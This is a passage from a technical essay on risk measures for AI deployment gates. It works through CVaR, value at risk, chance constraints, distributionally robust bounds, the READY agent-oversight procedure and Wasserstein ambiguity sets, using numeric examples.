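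The formula can be read as the expected cost to an operator who sets aside a reserve t in advance and pays twenty times the amount by which the loss exceeds it. Adding one unit to the reserve costs one unit and saves, on average, twenty times the probability that the loss exceeds the reserve. This is worthwhile while that probability is above 5%, so the best reserve is the value at risk. The expected cost is then the value at risk plus the average excess over it in the worst 5% of cases, which is the CVaR.

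Suppose an agent loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. With no reserve, the total is 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80. With a reserve of 10, it rises to 10 + 0.04 × 90/0.05 = 82. The total is lowest with no reserve, so the value at risk is 0 and the CVaR is 80.

The CVaR here is 80, because the worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which the agent loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing. People sometimes describe CVaR as the average of the losses above the value at risk, but that average would be 100, and the average of the losses at or above the value at risk would be 4. The 1999 article avoided this complication by assuming that losses vary smoothly. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the method to cases where a single loss value can have positive probability, as happens whenever an analyst works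 from a list of scenarios or a finite sample.

A CVaR gate returns go if the CVaR is at most b. For one action with a single possible harm of size H and an overall harm probability p below 5%, the CVaR is 20pH, so the gate is equivalent to an expected-risk gate with a threshold of b/20.

The two rules give different results when losses vary in size or accumulate. Over 1,000 actions under the three-theory belief, the average number of harmful events is 3.8, the 95% quantile is 10 and the CVaR is about 50.

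CVaR also works on beliefs about the harm probability. The worst 5% of the three-theory belief consists of the theory at 0.2, with its weight of 0.01, and 0.04 of the weight on the theory at 0.01. The average is (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.01)/0.05 = 0.048. For the two-theory belief it is 0.160, so that belief is worse by CVaR, even though its 95% quantile is lower (0.001 against 0.01). CVaR is also less sensitive to small changes in belief. Adding two percentage points to the weight on the bad theory in the two-theory belief raises the quantile from 0.001 to 0.2, but raises the CVaR only from 0.160 to 0.2.

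CVaR doesn't measure losses outside the worst 5%. An agent that loses 80 every time has the same CVaR, 80, as the agent that loses 100 one time in 25, but the first agent's average loss is twenty times as high. A CVaR limit therefore needs a second test for ordinary performance. CVaR also doesn't help when the average loss is infinite, because the average of the worst 5% is then infinite too.

### Why risks should not grow when they are added together

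Suppose an operator runs two such agents and their failures are independent. Each has a 95% value at risk of 0. The chance that neither fails is 0.96² = 0.9216, which is below 95%, so the pair has a 95% value at risk of 100. A gate with a limit of 50 would therefore pass each agent separately but reject the pair.

The CVaR of the pair is less than the sum of the two agents' CVaRs. Both agents fail with probability 0.0016, and exactly one fails with probability 0.0768, so the worst 5% of cases consist of a 0.0016 probability of losing 200 and a 0.0484 probability of losing 100. The average loss in those cases is (0.32 + 4.84)/0.05 = 103.2, while the two separate CVaRs add up to 80 + 80 = 160.

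In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) made this kind of behaviour one of four requirements for a sensible risk measure. If one proposal loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk must be at least as high. Adding a guaranteed loss of 10 must add 10 to the risk. Doubling every loss must double the risk. The risk of two proposals together must be no greater than the sum of their separate risks, which is called subadditivity. They called a measure "coherent" if it meets all four requirements.

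Expected loss and CVaR are both coherent. The variance penalty fails the first requirement because it can reject an option that can only do good. Value at risk fails the last requirement. Embrechts and Wang identify this failure as the key difference between value at risk and coherent measures such as CVaR. Value at risk meets the requirement if losses follow a bell curve, but losses from rare harms do not follow one.

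Larger numbers of agents make the difference more serious:

| Agents | Average loss | 95% value at risk | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Two, independent | 8 | 100 | 103.2 |
| A hundred, independent | 400 | 700 | 853 |
| A hundred that always fail together | 400 | 0 | 8,000 |

The last row could describe a hundred copies of one AI model with a shared flaw. They have a 4% chance of losing 10,000 at once, yet value at risk ranks them as safer than a hundred independent agents. An operator who had approved each agent at a CVaR of 80 would know that the CVaR of the total could not exceed 8,000, however the failures were linked. That bound is exact if all the agents fail together and nearly ten times too high if they are independent. Approving each agent at a value at risk of 0 gives no such bound. It also lets a developer get a risky system approved by splitting it into parts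 and submitting each one separately.

Coherence is useful, but a reasonable person can do without it. The exponential risk-adjusted value V fails the last two requirements because it treats a doubled loss as more than twice as bad. An operator who can repair the damage from one failure but not from two at once may want a measure with this property.

### CVaR as a worst case over distributions

Every coherent risk measure on a finite list of outcomes is the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For the 95% CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/0.05, or 20. An opponent maximizing the expected loss would raise the probability of the worst outcome twentyfold, then move on to the next worst, until the probabilities add up to 1.

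For the single agent, the opponent raises the probability of losing 100 from 0.04 to 0.8, so the expected loss is 80. For the pair, the opponent raises the probability of losing 200 from 0.0016 to 0.032 and puts the remaining 0.968 on losing 100, which is allowed because 20 × 0.0768 is greater than 0.968. The expected loss is 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 100 = 103.2, as before.

This is much like the opponent behind the variance penalty, except that a fixed cap on changes to the probabilities replaces the gradually rising penalty. It also makes the level easier to choose. A developer who applies the 95% CVaR to the three-theory belief acts as if the worst theory had a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.01. That is sensible if the developer thinks the weight on a bad theory could be twenty times too low.

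*Distributions or Quantiles?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) places expected loss and CVaR among the spectral risk measures, a family of coherent risk measures. Each is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the loss, with worse quantiles getting at least as much weight as better ones. Expected loss weights all quantiles equally. The 95% CVaR gives a weight of 20 to the worst 5% and none to the rest. Value at risk is not in the family because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on worse ones.

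### Computing the rules

If a gate has one fixed proposal and a list of possible losses, all three measures are easy to calculate by sorting the losses and taking an average. The calculation becomes difficult when the operator must also choose settings, such as how much work to give each agent or how strict to make each filter, and wants the best combination that stays within the limit.

Suppose the operator divides a job between the two independent agents and gives a share x to the first. The first agent loses 100x if it fails, and the second loses 100(1 − x). The chance constraint requires a total loss of at most 10 with probability at least 95%. If x is 0.9 or more, only a failure of the first agent exceeds the limit, so the chance of a violation is 4% and the plan passes. The plan also passes if x is 0.1 or less, with the agents' roles reversed. If x is between 0.1 and 0.9, either failure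 exceeds the limit, so the chance of a violation is 7.84% and the plan fails.

The acceptable plans thus form two separate groups. Such a set is non-convex, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable. Software that improves a plan in small steps cannot get from one group to the other, and with many agents the number of groups can become very large. CVaR does not have this problem. For x of at least one half, it is 23.2 + 56.8x, so a CVaR limit of 60 allows all splits from about 35–65 to 65–35 and no others. CVaR falls as the work is divided more evenly, whereas the chance constraint with a limit of 10 forbids dividing the work.

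Nemirovski and Shapiro point out a second difficulty. Even checking a single plan may require random simulation, which takes too much computation when the permitted chance of violation is small. An efficient method needs both a convex set of acceptable plans and a probability of violation that one can compute, and they call this combination a "rare commodity". In one of their examples, the loss is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. The acceptable set is convex, but no fast algorithm can compute the probability to high precision unless P = NP, which would make many apparently hard problems easy. Nemirovski (2012) concludes in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* that chance-constrained problems are in general intractable as they stand.

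The best-known exception is a weighted sum of quantities that follow a joint bell curve, with the settings as the weights. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which depend on the settings, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formulas give

value at risk = μ + 1.645σ and CVaR = μ + 2.063σ

at the 95% level. Here μ is a linear function of the settings and σ is the length of a vector that depends linearly on them. A limit on such a sum is a second-order cone constraint, which standard software handles even with thousands of settings. The two measures then differ only in the multiplier, and a 95% CVaR gate is the same as a 98% value-at-risk gate.

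The bell curve fits rare harms very poorly. The single agent has a mean loss of 4 and a standard deviation of 19.6, so these formulas would give a value at risk of 36, when the true figure is 0, and a CVaR of 44, when the true figure is 80.

Without the bell-curve assumption, the usual remedy is to replace the chance constraint with a stricter, convex one. The chance of a violation is the average of a step function that is 0 while the loss is within the limit and 1 beyond it. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the step with a ramp that starts rising from 0 at some point below the limit, reaches 1 at the limit and keeps rising. The ramp is never below the step, so if its average is at most 5%, the chance of a violation is also at most 5%. With the most favourable starting point, this condition is equivalent to the CVaR being at most b. Nemirovski and Shapiro prove that no other convex curve used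 in this way gives a closer approximation.

If the loss is linear in the settings, choosing the settings that minimise CVaR over a sample of possible losses is a linear program. Rockafellar and Uryasev add one variable per sampled case for the excess over t, and solving the program also gives the value at risk. With a limit of 10, the stricter CVaR constraint rejects the single agent that the chance constraint accepts.

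For a sum of many independent losses, even the ramp can be hard to average. Nemirovski and Shapiro's alternative is an exponential curve, which is looser but easier, because the average of e^(aL) for the sum is the product of the averages for its parts. The gate then returns go if, for some positive a,

V + ln(20)/a ≤ b,

where V is the exponential risk-adjusted value. An operator who already uses V can therefore get a 95% guarantee by adding a margin of about 3/a. For the hundred independent agents, the best choice of a gives 963, somewhat above the CVaR of 853.

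### Replacing the constraint with samples

The scenario approach avoids calculating probabilities altogether. The operator draws N random cases and chooses the best settings that keep the loss within the limit in every one of them. Those settings might still violate the true chance constraint if the draw was a lucky one. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a bound from Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi on how many cases are enough:

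N ≥ (2n/α) ln(12/α) + (2/α) ln(2/δ) + 2n,

where n is the number of settings, α is the permitted chance of violation and δ is the permitted chance of a misleading sample. With 200 settings and both chances at 1%, the answer is 285,063 cases. Campi and Simone Garatti later proved a much sharper bound, under which fewer than 24,000 are enough.

These bounds hold for any distribution, even one the operator does not know. They require the loss to be a convex function of the settings and the cases to be independent draws from the conditions in which the system will run. Test prompts that a laboratory wrote itself do not meet the second requirement. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/α or slightly faster, so the approach is much better suited to limiting common errors than rare disasters.

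### One limit or several

A gate often has several limits, for example on lost data, leaked personal information and money spent. Single chance constraints require each limit to hold with probability at least 95%, while a joint chance constraint requires all of them to hold at once with that probability. If a gate has ten limits and violations are independent, single constraints guarantee only a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, that all the limits hold.

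The simplest way to meet a joint constraint is to divide the permitted 5% among the ten limits, allowing each a 0.5% chance of violation. This works however the violations are linked, but it can be stricter than necessary. If one fault causes all ten violations at once, allowing 5% for each would be enough. Another way is to combine the limits into a single constraint on the largest violation, but Nemirovski and Shapiro warn that this may destroy the simple structure that made the separate constraints easy to compute.

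Developers of release gates should state whether a guarantee applies to each check separately or to all checks together, because the two are easily confused. If a model has to pass ten critical checks, a 95% guarantee on each one can be far weaker than a 95% guarantee that the model passes all ten.

### Quantile rules as worst cases over a set

The quantile rule is a worst-case rule with some of the cases removed. Simeone (2026) proves this in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* for an agent that knows the probability of each state of the world given what it has observed, and wants to maximise the benefit it can guarantee with probability 95%. The best action for this agent is the one with the highest worst-case benefit across a well-chosen prediction set, which is a set of states that contains the true one with at least 95% probability.

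The proof is short. For a given action, let v be the highest benefit that the action achieves with probability at least 95%. The states in which it achieves at least v form a prediction set, and the worst benefit in that set is at least v. No prediction set can have a worst benefit higher than v, because the action would then achieve that higher benefit with probability at least 95%, which contradicts the definition of v. The quantile v is therefore the highest worst-case benefit that any prediction set offers for that action. Choosing the action and the set together to maximize the worst-case benefit gives the result.

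Under the three-theory belief, the best prediction set contains the theories at 0.001 and 0.01, and its worst case is the 95% quantile, 0.01. Under the two-theory belief, the best set contains only the theory at 0.001. A set containing both theories would also be valid, but its guarantee of 0.2 would be needlessly cautious. Simeone shows that any prediction set gives a valid guarantee, but getting the best one requires choosing the set well.

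The "well-chosen" set leaves out the states that would do the most harm, up to a total probability of 5%. That is a fair way to ignore freak delays when choosing a route to the airport, but it discards the most dangerous theories first when someone is deciding whether to release a model.

In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities. Conformal prediction builds prediction sets from past data without knowing the distribution, but its usual guarantee, that the sets are right in 95% of cases, holds only on average over all observations. Simeone reports that 2025 work on risk-averse conformal prediction extends the result to this weaker guarantee, with a suitable average in place of the quantile. If 90% of an agent's proposals are routine and the sets are right for 99% of them, the overall average can still reach 95% when the sets are right for only 59% of the unusual proposals. The operator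 probably needs the gate most for those.

### An agent gate with a limit on tail losses

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these ideas in READY, a procedure from the data company Scale AI for deciding whether a company can put an AI agent to work. READY evaluates the agent together with an oversight policy, a rule for which of the agent's results go to a human reviewer. It searches for the cheapest policy that reaches a required success rate and, if the company wants, also meets a limit on losses, set either as a chance constraint or as a limit on CVaR. Because CVaR measures only the worst cases, the required success rate is needed to cover the ordinary ones.

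Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 16 agent systems that answered 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The policy accepted an answer if the agent's stated confidence was high enough and otherwise sent it to a reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues assumed the reviewer was right 90% of the time. They chose the confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if a lower confidence bound on the success rate, not just the measured rate, reached the target.

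Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% success rate, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%, because its stated confidence was better at picking out its mistakes.

The CVaR test works similarly. The company must fix the loss function, the level and the limit before anyone sees the test results. READY calculates the CVaR of the losses on the test cases, then repeatedly draws samples of the same size from those cases with replacement and recalculates the CVaR each time. This technique, called the bootstrap, gives an upper confidence bound, and the agent passes only if the bound is within the limit. If several cases come from one patient, READY draws them together because they are not independent.

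Chatrath and colleagues warn that the tail may contain too few cases to estimate CVaR reliably. A 99% CVaR depends mainly on the worst 1% of outcomes, which is fewer than four of the 375 test cases in their study. READY reports how many observations contribute to the estimate. If those observations do not support a precise enough bound, the verdict should be "insufficient evidence", and the company is not allowed to loosen the limit to get a pass.

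That warning deserves even more weight than the paper gives it, because the bootstrap can look most precise when the sample contains the least information about the tail. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance per case of losing 100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its true 99% CVaR is 10,000. There is a 69% chance that 375 test cases contain no such loss, in which case the CVaR of every resample is zero, and so is the upper bound. The spread of the resamples would not reveal the problem, but the count of tail observations would, so a company that uses this kind of gate should set a minimum for that count before it runs the test.

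## Worst cases when only averages and variances are known

An operator who doesn't know the full loss distribution may still trust a few summary figures, such as the average and variance of the losses. The operator can then ask what must be true of every distribution that matches those figures.

### Between one distribution and none

Let x stand for the settings an operator can choose, Z for the uncertain quantities and L(x, Z) for the loss. Stochastic programming, which George Dantzig and Martin Beale introduced independently in 1955, assumes one known distribution P for Z and picks the x with the lowest expected loss. Classical robust optimization, which goes back to a 1973 article by Allen Soyster, takes a set of possible values of Z, without probabilities, and picks the x whose largest loss over that set is smallest.

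Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lies between the two. It picks the x that minimises

the highest value of E_P[L(x, Z)] over all distributions P in 𝒫,

where 𝒫, the ambiguity set, is a set of probability distributions for Z. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, this is stochastic programming. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on a given range of values, it is classical robust optimization, because one of those distributions puts all the probability on the worst value. Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a response to the faults of both: stochastic programs can go badly wrong if P is wrong, and robust ones can be too cautious because they treat every value in the range alike.

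A gate that only accepts or rejects a fixed proposal has no x to choose. It returns go if the highest expected loss over 𝒫 is at or below the threshold. It can also limit a quantile or the CVaR by requiring every distribution in 𝒫 to meet the limit.

The three theories in the running example form a very small ambiguity set. A moment set is much larger, since it contains every distribution that agrees with certain averages, such as the mean loss and the mean squared loss. Suppose an operator knows only that losses are never negative and average 4. The chance of losing 100 or more is then at most 4%, since a higher chance would push the average above 4. This bound, Markov's inequality, is the tightest possible without more information, because the agent that loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing reaches it.

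Moment sets add nothing when the loss is either 0 or H. The mean is then pH, where p is the probability of harm, so knowing the mean determines p and therefore the whole distribution, including the variance. The ambiguity set contains only that distribution, so the worst-case rule gives the same answer as the expected-risk rule. Moment sets are useful only if losses vary in size or accumulate, or if the mean is itself an estimate.

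### Scarf's stock-ordering problem

DRO began with a shop. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock to order when the shopkeeper knows the mean demand μ and its standard deviation σ but not the shape of the distribution. If the shopkeeper orders a units more than μ, the expected shortage (the average number of units that customers want and cannot get) is at most

½ × (√(a² + σ²) − a).

If demand has a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, an order of 120 units leaves an expected shortage of at most 4.1 units. If demand were normally distributed, the expected shortage would be 1.7 units.

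The proof uses a parabola to bound the shortage. On a graph of shortage against demand, the shortage is zero until demand reaches the order, and then it rises in a straight line. If a parabola never falls below this bent line, the average shortage cannot exceed the parabola's average height, which depends only on the mean and variance of demand and is therefore the same for every distribution in the set. Scarf's formula is the average height of the lowest such parabola. It touches the bent line at two points, one on each side of the order, and a distribution that puts all its probability on those two points has exactly that average shortage. In the example, demand would be about 92 with probability 85% and about 148 with probability 15%.

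### The price of not knowing the shape

The same method gives a limit on the chance of a large loss. Suppose the loss L has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the operator wants to know how likely it is to reach μ + kσ. For any positive s, the parabola

(L − μ + s)² / (kσ + s)²

is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever L reaches μ + kσ. Its average, (σ² + s²)/(kσ + s)², is therefore an upper bound on the chance. The bound is lowest at s = σ/k, where it equals

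1/(1 + k²).

This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's inequality. To keep the chance of a violation at or below ε, k must be at least √((1 − ε)/ε). A loss therefore stays within a limit b with probability at least 1 − ε, under every distribution with this mean and variance, exactly when

μ + √((1 − ε)/ε) × σ ≤ b.

Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2015), in *A distributionally robust perspective on uncertainty quantification and chance constrained programming*, derive this robust chance constraint as one case of a general method. A bell curve gives a condition of the same form with a smaller multiplier:

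| Allowed chance of violation | Multiplier for a bell curve | Multiplier if only mean and variance are known |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |

The gap widens quickly as the gate gets stricter. For a loss with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, an operator who accepts a 0.1% chance of violation has to plan for a loss of 162 if the distribution is normal, but 732 if only the mean and variance are known. In the second case, making the accepted chance 100 times smaller makes the margin above the mean about ten times larger, so a gate for very rare disasters that relies only on a mean and a variance will reject almost everything.

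Scarf's bound leads to the same multiplier for CVaR. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, we can replace the expected excess over the reserve with Scarf's worst case and choose the reserve that minimizes the result, which gives μ + 4.36σ at the 95% level. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the result is the same whether one picks the reserve or the worst distribution first. An operator who knows only the mean and variance therefore gets the same answer from a worst-case quantile as from a worst-case CVaR, because the worst distribution has no losses beyond the quantile.

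### Is the worst distribution believable?

At the 5% level, the worst distribution puts 95% of the probability at 0.23 standard deviations below the mean and the other 5% at 4.36 above it. This would be an implausible distribution for newspaper demand.

The losses from an AI agent might resemble the supposedly artificial worst case, because a hidden flaw produces much the same pattern, with small losses nearly always and a cluster of very large ones. For the agent that loses 100 with probability 0.04, the mean-variance bound on the 95% CVaR is 89, and the true value is 80. The bound is a little high because the worst-case distribution includes a gain of about 0.5, which this agent cannot make. The match is even closer for the three-theory belief. Over 1,000 actions, the worst-case 99% CVaR of the number of harmful events is just over 202, and the actual figure is about 200 because the worst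 1% of cases are the ones in which the bad theory is true.

A stronger objection is that the worst-case distribution depends on the chosen level. At the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of a loss 4.36 standard deviations above the mean. At the 0.1% level, it has a 0.1% chance of a loss 31.6 standard deviations above the mean. Either loss accounts for the entire variance, so no single distribution can have both, and a gate with limits at both levels guards against two incompatible cases.

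The bound is tighter if the distribution is assumed to have a single peak. The chance of reaching μ + kσ is then at most 4/9 of Cantelli's bound, provided k is at least about 1.3. The 5% multiplier drops from 4.36 to 2.81, and the 1% multiplier from 9.95 to 6.59. The worst single-peaked distribution at the 5% level has an 85% chance of a loss 0.36 standard deviations below the mean, and spreads the other 15% evenly between that point and 4.39 standard deviations above the mean. Hanasusanto and colleagues call sets of distributions restricted in this way Gauss ambiguity sets, after an inequality that Gauss published in 1821.

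A single peak is a natural assumption for measurement errors, or for a cost made up of many small, unrelated items. The assumption is hard to defend for a model that may have a hidden flaw. Under the three-theory belief, the number of harmful events in 10,000 actions is likely to be near 10, near 100 or near 2,000, so the distribution has three peaks. Assuming one peak rules out the separate cluster of very bad outcomes that the gate is meant to catch.

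An operator can also replace the variance with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. Postek, Ben-Tal and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Optimization with Ambiguous Stochastic Constraints Under Mean and Dispersion Information*, use a 1972 result for quantities with a known range. If the damage is a convex function of the loss, so that each further unit does at least as much damage as the one before, the worst distribution has only three points: the lowest value, the mean and the highest value. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 100, average 4 and have a mean absolute deviation of 3. The worst distribution then gives 0 with probability 0.375, 4 with probability 0.609 and 100 with probability 0.016. If damage grows with the square of the loss, the expected damage is at most 166, compared with 400 if the operator knows only the range and the mean. The same distribution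 is the worst case for every convex damage function, so the objection about incompatible situations does not apply to limits on expected damage when damage is convex.

### When the mean and variance are estimates

Operators usually estimate the mean and variance from a sample. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed an ambiguity set in 2010 that allows for errors in both. If a sample of losses has mean m and standard deviation s, the set contains every distribution for which

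(true mean − m)² ≤ γ₁s² and E[(L − m)²] ≤ γ₂s².

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ limit how wrong the estimates can be. With γ₁ = 0.01, the true mean can be up to a tenth of a standard deviation from the sample mean m. With γ₂ = 1.2, the average squared distance from m can be up to 20% larger than in the sample. The worst case is the highest value of Cantelli's formula over all means and variances that satisfy both conditions. At the 5% level it is m + 4.86s, compared with m + 4.36s when no error is allowed for.

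As Kuhn and colleagues report, Delage and Ye showed how to choose the constants so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence, given enough independent samples. The number needed depends on how extreme the losses can be. If the agent with the rare loss of 100,000 gets through its 375 test cases without one, the sample mean and standard deviation are both zero. Multiplying them by any constant still gives zero, so the set contains only the distribution in which the agent never loses anything. To avoid this, the operator needs to know a maximum loss in advance and collect a sample that is large relative to it. A moment set protects against not knowing the shape of the distribution, but not against a mean and variance that are far too low because the sample missed the rare large losses.

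### What a computer can solve

The calculation can be easier when only averages and variances are known than when the full distribution is known. If the loss is a weighted sum of uncertain quantities and the operator chooses the weights, the robust chance constraint is a second-order cone constraint, like the ordinary one for a joint bell curve but with a different multiplier. In the earlier example of a job divided between two independent agents, the ordinary chance constraint with a limit of 10 allowed two separate groups of plans. The robust constraint never separates the allowed plans into groups like this. With a limit of 70, it allows every split from 28–72 to 72–28. However, it is more cautious. An operator who knew the full distribution could accept any split at a limit of 70, and at a limit of 10 the robust constraint allows none.

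Adding true information, chiefly that the quantities are independent, can make the calculation hard again. For independent quantities with known ranges, means and mean absolute deviations, the worst distribution combines three points for each quantity, so 20 quantities give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Postek and colleagues offer looser bounds that avoid enumerating them all when the loss depends only on a weighted sum of the quantities.

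Enforcing several limits jointly is also difficult. Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information*, prove that a joint constraint reduces to a manageable conic program under three conditions. The operator's choices must not multiply the uncertain quantities. The range of those quantities must be a cone, such as all non-negative values, which excludes an upper limit. The measure of spread must double when every deviation doubles, as the mean absolute deviation does and the variance does not. They solved problems of this kind with more than 320,000 safety conditions. If any of the three requirements fails, even mildly, the general problem becomes strongly NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Giving each uncertain quantity a lowest and a highest value is enough to cause this. An operator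 can ignore the upper limits on the uncertain quantities and solve the easier problem, which is safe but stricter than necessary.

These results are about choosing the best settings, but a gate usually has a fixed proposal. For that case, Hanasusanto and colleagues (2015) show how to efficiently compute the worst-case chance of breaking any of several linear limits. Their method works for a wide range of moment sets, including ones with upper and lower bounds. With ten limits, the worst-case distribution needs at most eleven scenarios, one that breaks each limit and one that breaks none, so the people who run the gate can read them and judge whether they could happen.

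### Bounding the chance of reaching an unsafe state

An action gate may require an estimate of the probability that a system will become unsafe within the next few minutes. Loureiro and Cunis (2026), in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, compute upper bounds on that probability for a system that follows known equations of motion from an uncertain starting point.

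The paper's first example has a single variable that starts between −0.5 and 0.5, with mean 0 and mean square 0.05. The variable grows according to a fixed equation, and the unsafe region runs from 0.5 to 1. The upper bound on the chance of entering that region within one unit of time is about 0.31. In a simulation of 10,000 starting points from one distribution with the same mean and variance, the chance was 0.0794.

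The bound is nearly four times the simulated figure, but it is the tightest possible when only the mean and variance are known. Solving the equation shows that the variable reaches the unsafe region in time if it starts above about 0.33, which is 1.48 standard deviations above the mean. Cantelli's inequality then gives a bound of 1/(1 + 1.48²), or 0.31. A distribution with a 31% chance of starting at 0.33 and a 69% chance of starting at −0.15 attains this bound. Loureiro and Cunis simulated a distribution with a single peak, and assuming one peak would lower the bound to 0.14. Most of the gap between 0.31 and 0.08 therefore comes from allowing distributions with two peaks.

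The second example is an uncontrolled object in orbit that may pass close to a satellite within 500 seconds. If six moments of its starting position and velocity are known exactly, the upper bound on its chance of entering the danger zone settles at about 0.62. If the moments may be off by 0.8%, the bound rises to about 0.91. Either value would trigger an evasive manoeuvre under any ordinary collision limit.

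An error of 0.8% has a large effect here because it applies to the mean and the mean square separately, and the variance is the small difference between the mean square and the square of the mean. In the units of the example, one coordinate of the starting position has mean 0.9754 and mean square 1.0015, so its variance is 0.050. Lowering the mean and raising the mean square by 0.8% each increases the variance to 0.073, or by almost half. An operator who sets error margins for a gate should therefore set them on the variance directly.

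The orbit bounds are also more conservative than the moments require. For a danger zone far from the object's expected path, the bound is still 0.52, though Loureiro and Cunis think the true probability is much lower. Their method approaches the exact worst case through increasingly large calculations, and the bound of 0.62 already took 51 seconds to compute on a laptop processor. A gate with only a few seconds to decide may have to stop an action because the calculation is crude, even when the mean and variance are enough to show that the action is safe.

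## Worst cases over distributions close to the test data

A mean and a variance leave out most of what an operator learns from testing. For example, they do not show that an agent with no failures in 1,000 tests was one mistyped path away from deleting a customer's files in 100 of them. The alternative is to keep every test result and guard against all distributions close to the observed one, though much depends on how "close" is defined.

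### Moving probability

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total effort it takes to turn one into the other by moving probability. Moving an amount w of probability over a distance d takes effort w × d. Computer scientists call this the earth mover's distance.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, start from the observed distribution, which gives each of N tests a probability of 1/N. Their ambiguity set is a ball of radius θ around this distribution, containing every distribution within Wasserstein distance θ of it. When θ is zero, the ball contains only the observed distribution.

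The distances here are between situations, such as prompts or records of what an agent has done so far, and the loss depends on the situation. An operator could instead build a ball from distances between losses, but the worst case over that ball would just be the average loss plus θ.

Suppose none of 1,000 tests ended in harm. In 100 of them the agent was at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest situation in which it does harm, and in the other 900 it was at a distance of 2. With a radius of 0.01, the imaginary opponent can move tests by a total distance of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. That is enough to move 20 of the near tests into harm, so the worst-case harm probability is 2%. With a radius of 0.1, the total distance is 100. Moving all 100 near tests into harm uses 50, and the remaining 50 is enough to move 25 of the far ones, so the worst-case harm probability is 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%.

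Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) explain in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* that this nearest-first procedure is exact. They also use it in reverse, starting from the limit on the harm probability to find the largest radius that meets it. Moving the nearest 5% of the tests into harm takes an effort of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so a gate with a 5% limit returns go for any radius up to 0.025. An operator can therefore report the radius at which a proposal would fail, and the people in charge can discuss whether a shift of that size is plausible.

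### Putting a price on distance

For losses of varying size, the worst case comes from a formula with one unknown, a price λ per unit of distance:

worst-case expected loss = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λθ + the average over the tests of max over z of [L(z) − λ × d(z, test)] }.

Here L(z) is the loss in situation z, and d(z, test) is the distance from z to the test. For each test, the formula takes the highest value of the loss minus λ times the distance. For any λ ≥ 0, the result is an upper bound on the worst case. A distribution in the ball has an average distance of at most θ from the tests, so its expected loss is at most λθ plus its average of loss minus λ times distance. That average can't exceed the average of the highest values for each test. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that the lowest such bound over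 all λ ≥ 0 equals the worst case under mild conditions, for any distance and any reference distribution.

In the gate example, L is 1 in harmful situations and 0 elsewhere. With a radius of 0.01, the best penalty is 2 per unit of distance. Moving a near test to a harmful situation then adds 1 unit of loss and incurs a penalty of 1, so the average term is zero and the worst case is 2 × 0.01 = 2%. With a radius of 0.1, the best penalty is 0.5 per unit of distance. Moving a near test then yields 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and moving a far one yields nothing. Since 10% of the tests are near, the worst case is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 12.5%.

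If the loss never rises by more than S per unit of distance, the formula becomes very simple. At a price of S no move is worth making, so the worst case is at most

the average loss in the tests + θ × S.

The smallest such S is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Gao (2020) notes in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the worst case equals this sum if the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate indefinitely. With an average loss of 4, a steepest slope of 50 and a radius of 0.1, the worst case is then 4 + 50 × 0.1 = 9. The slope plays the same role here as the variance does when an operator expresses distrust through a small divergence penalty.

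When a harm either happens or doesn't, the loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite slope. The pricing formula in effect replaces the jump with a ramp that falls from 1 at the edge of the harmful region to 0 at a distance of 1/λ, and then optimizes the ramp's width.

A loss can also grow too fast for the method. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the loss grows with the square of the distance, and the worst case is infinite at any positive radius. With a radius of 0.01, the opponent can move a probability of one in 100,000 to a distance of 1,000, where the loss is a million, and the expected loss is 10. Moving one in 100 million to a distance of a million raises the expected loss to 10,000. An operator who expects damage to grow faster than the number of failures can either limit how far away a situation can be or count squared distance, rather than distance, against the radius.

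### Balls that only reweight what testers saw

The other common ball uses a divergence, which takes no account of how far apart two situations are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tests ended in harm, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the observed one, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most 0.05. The worst-case harm probability is then the largest p for which

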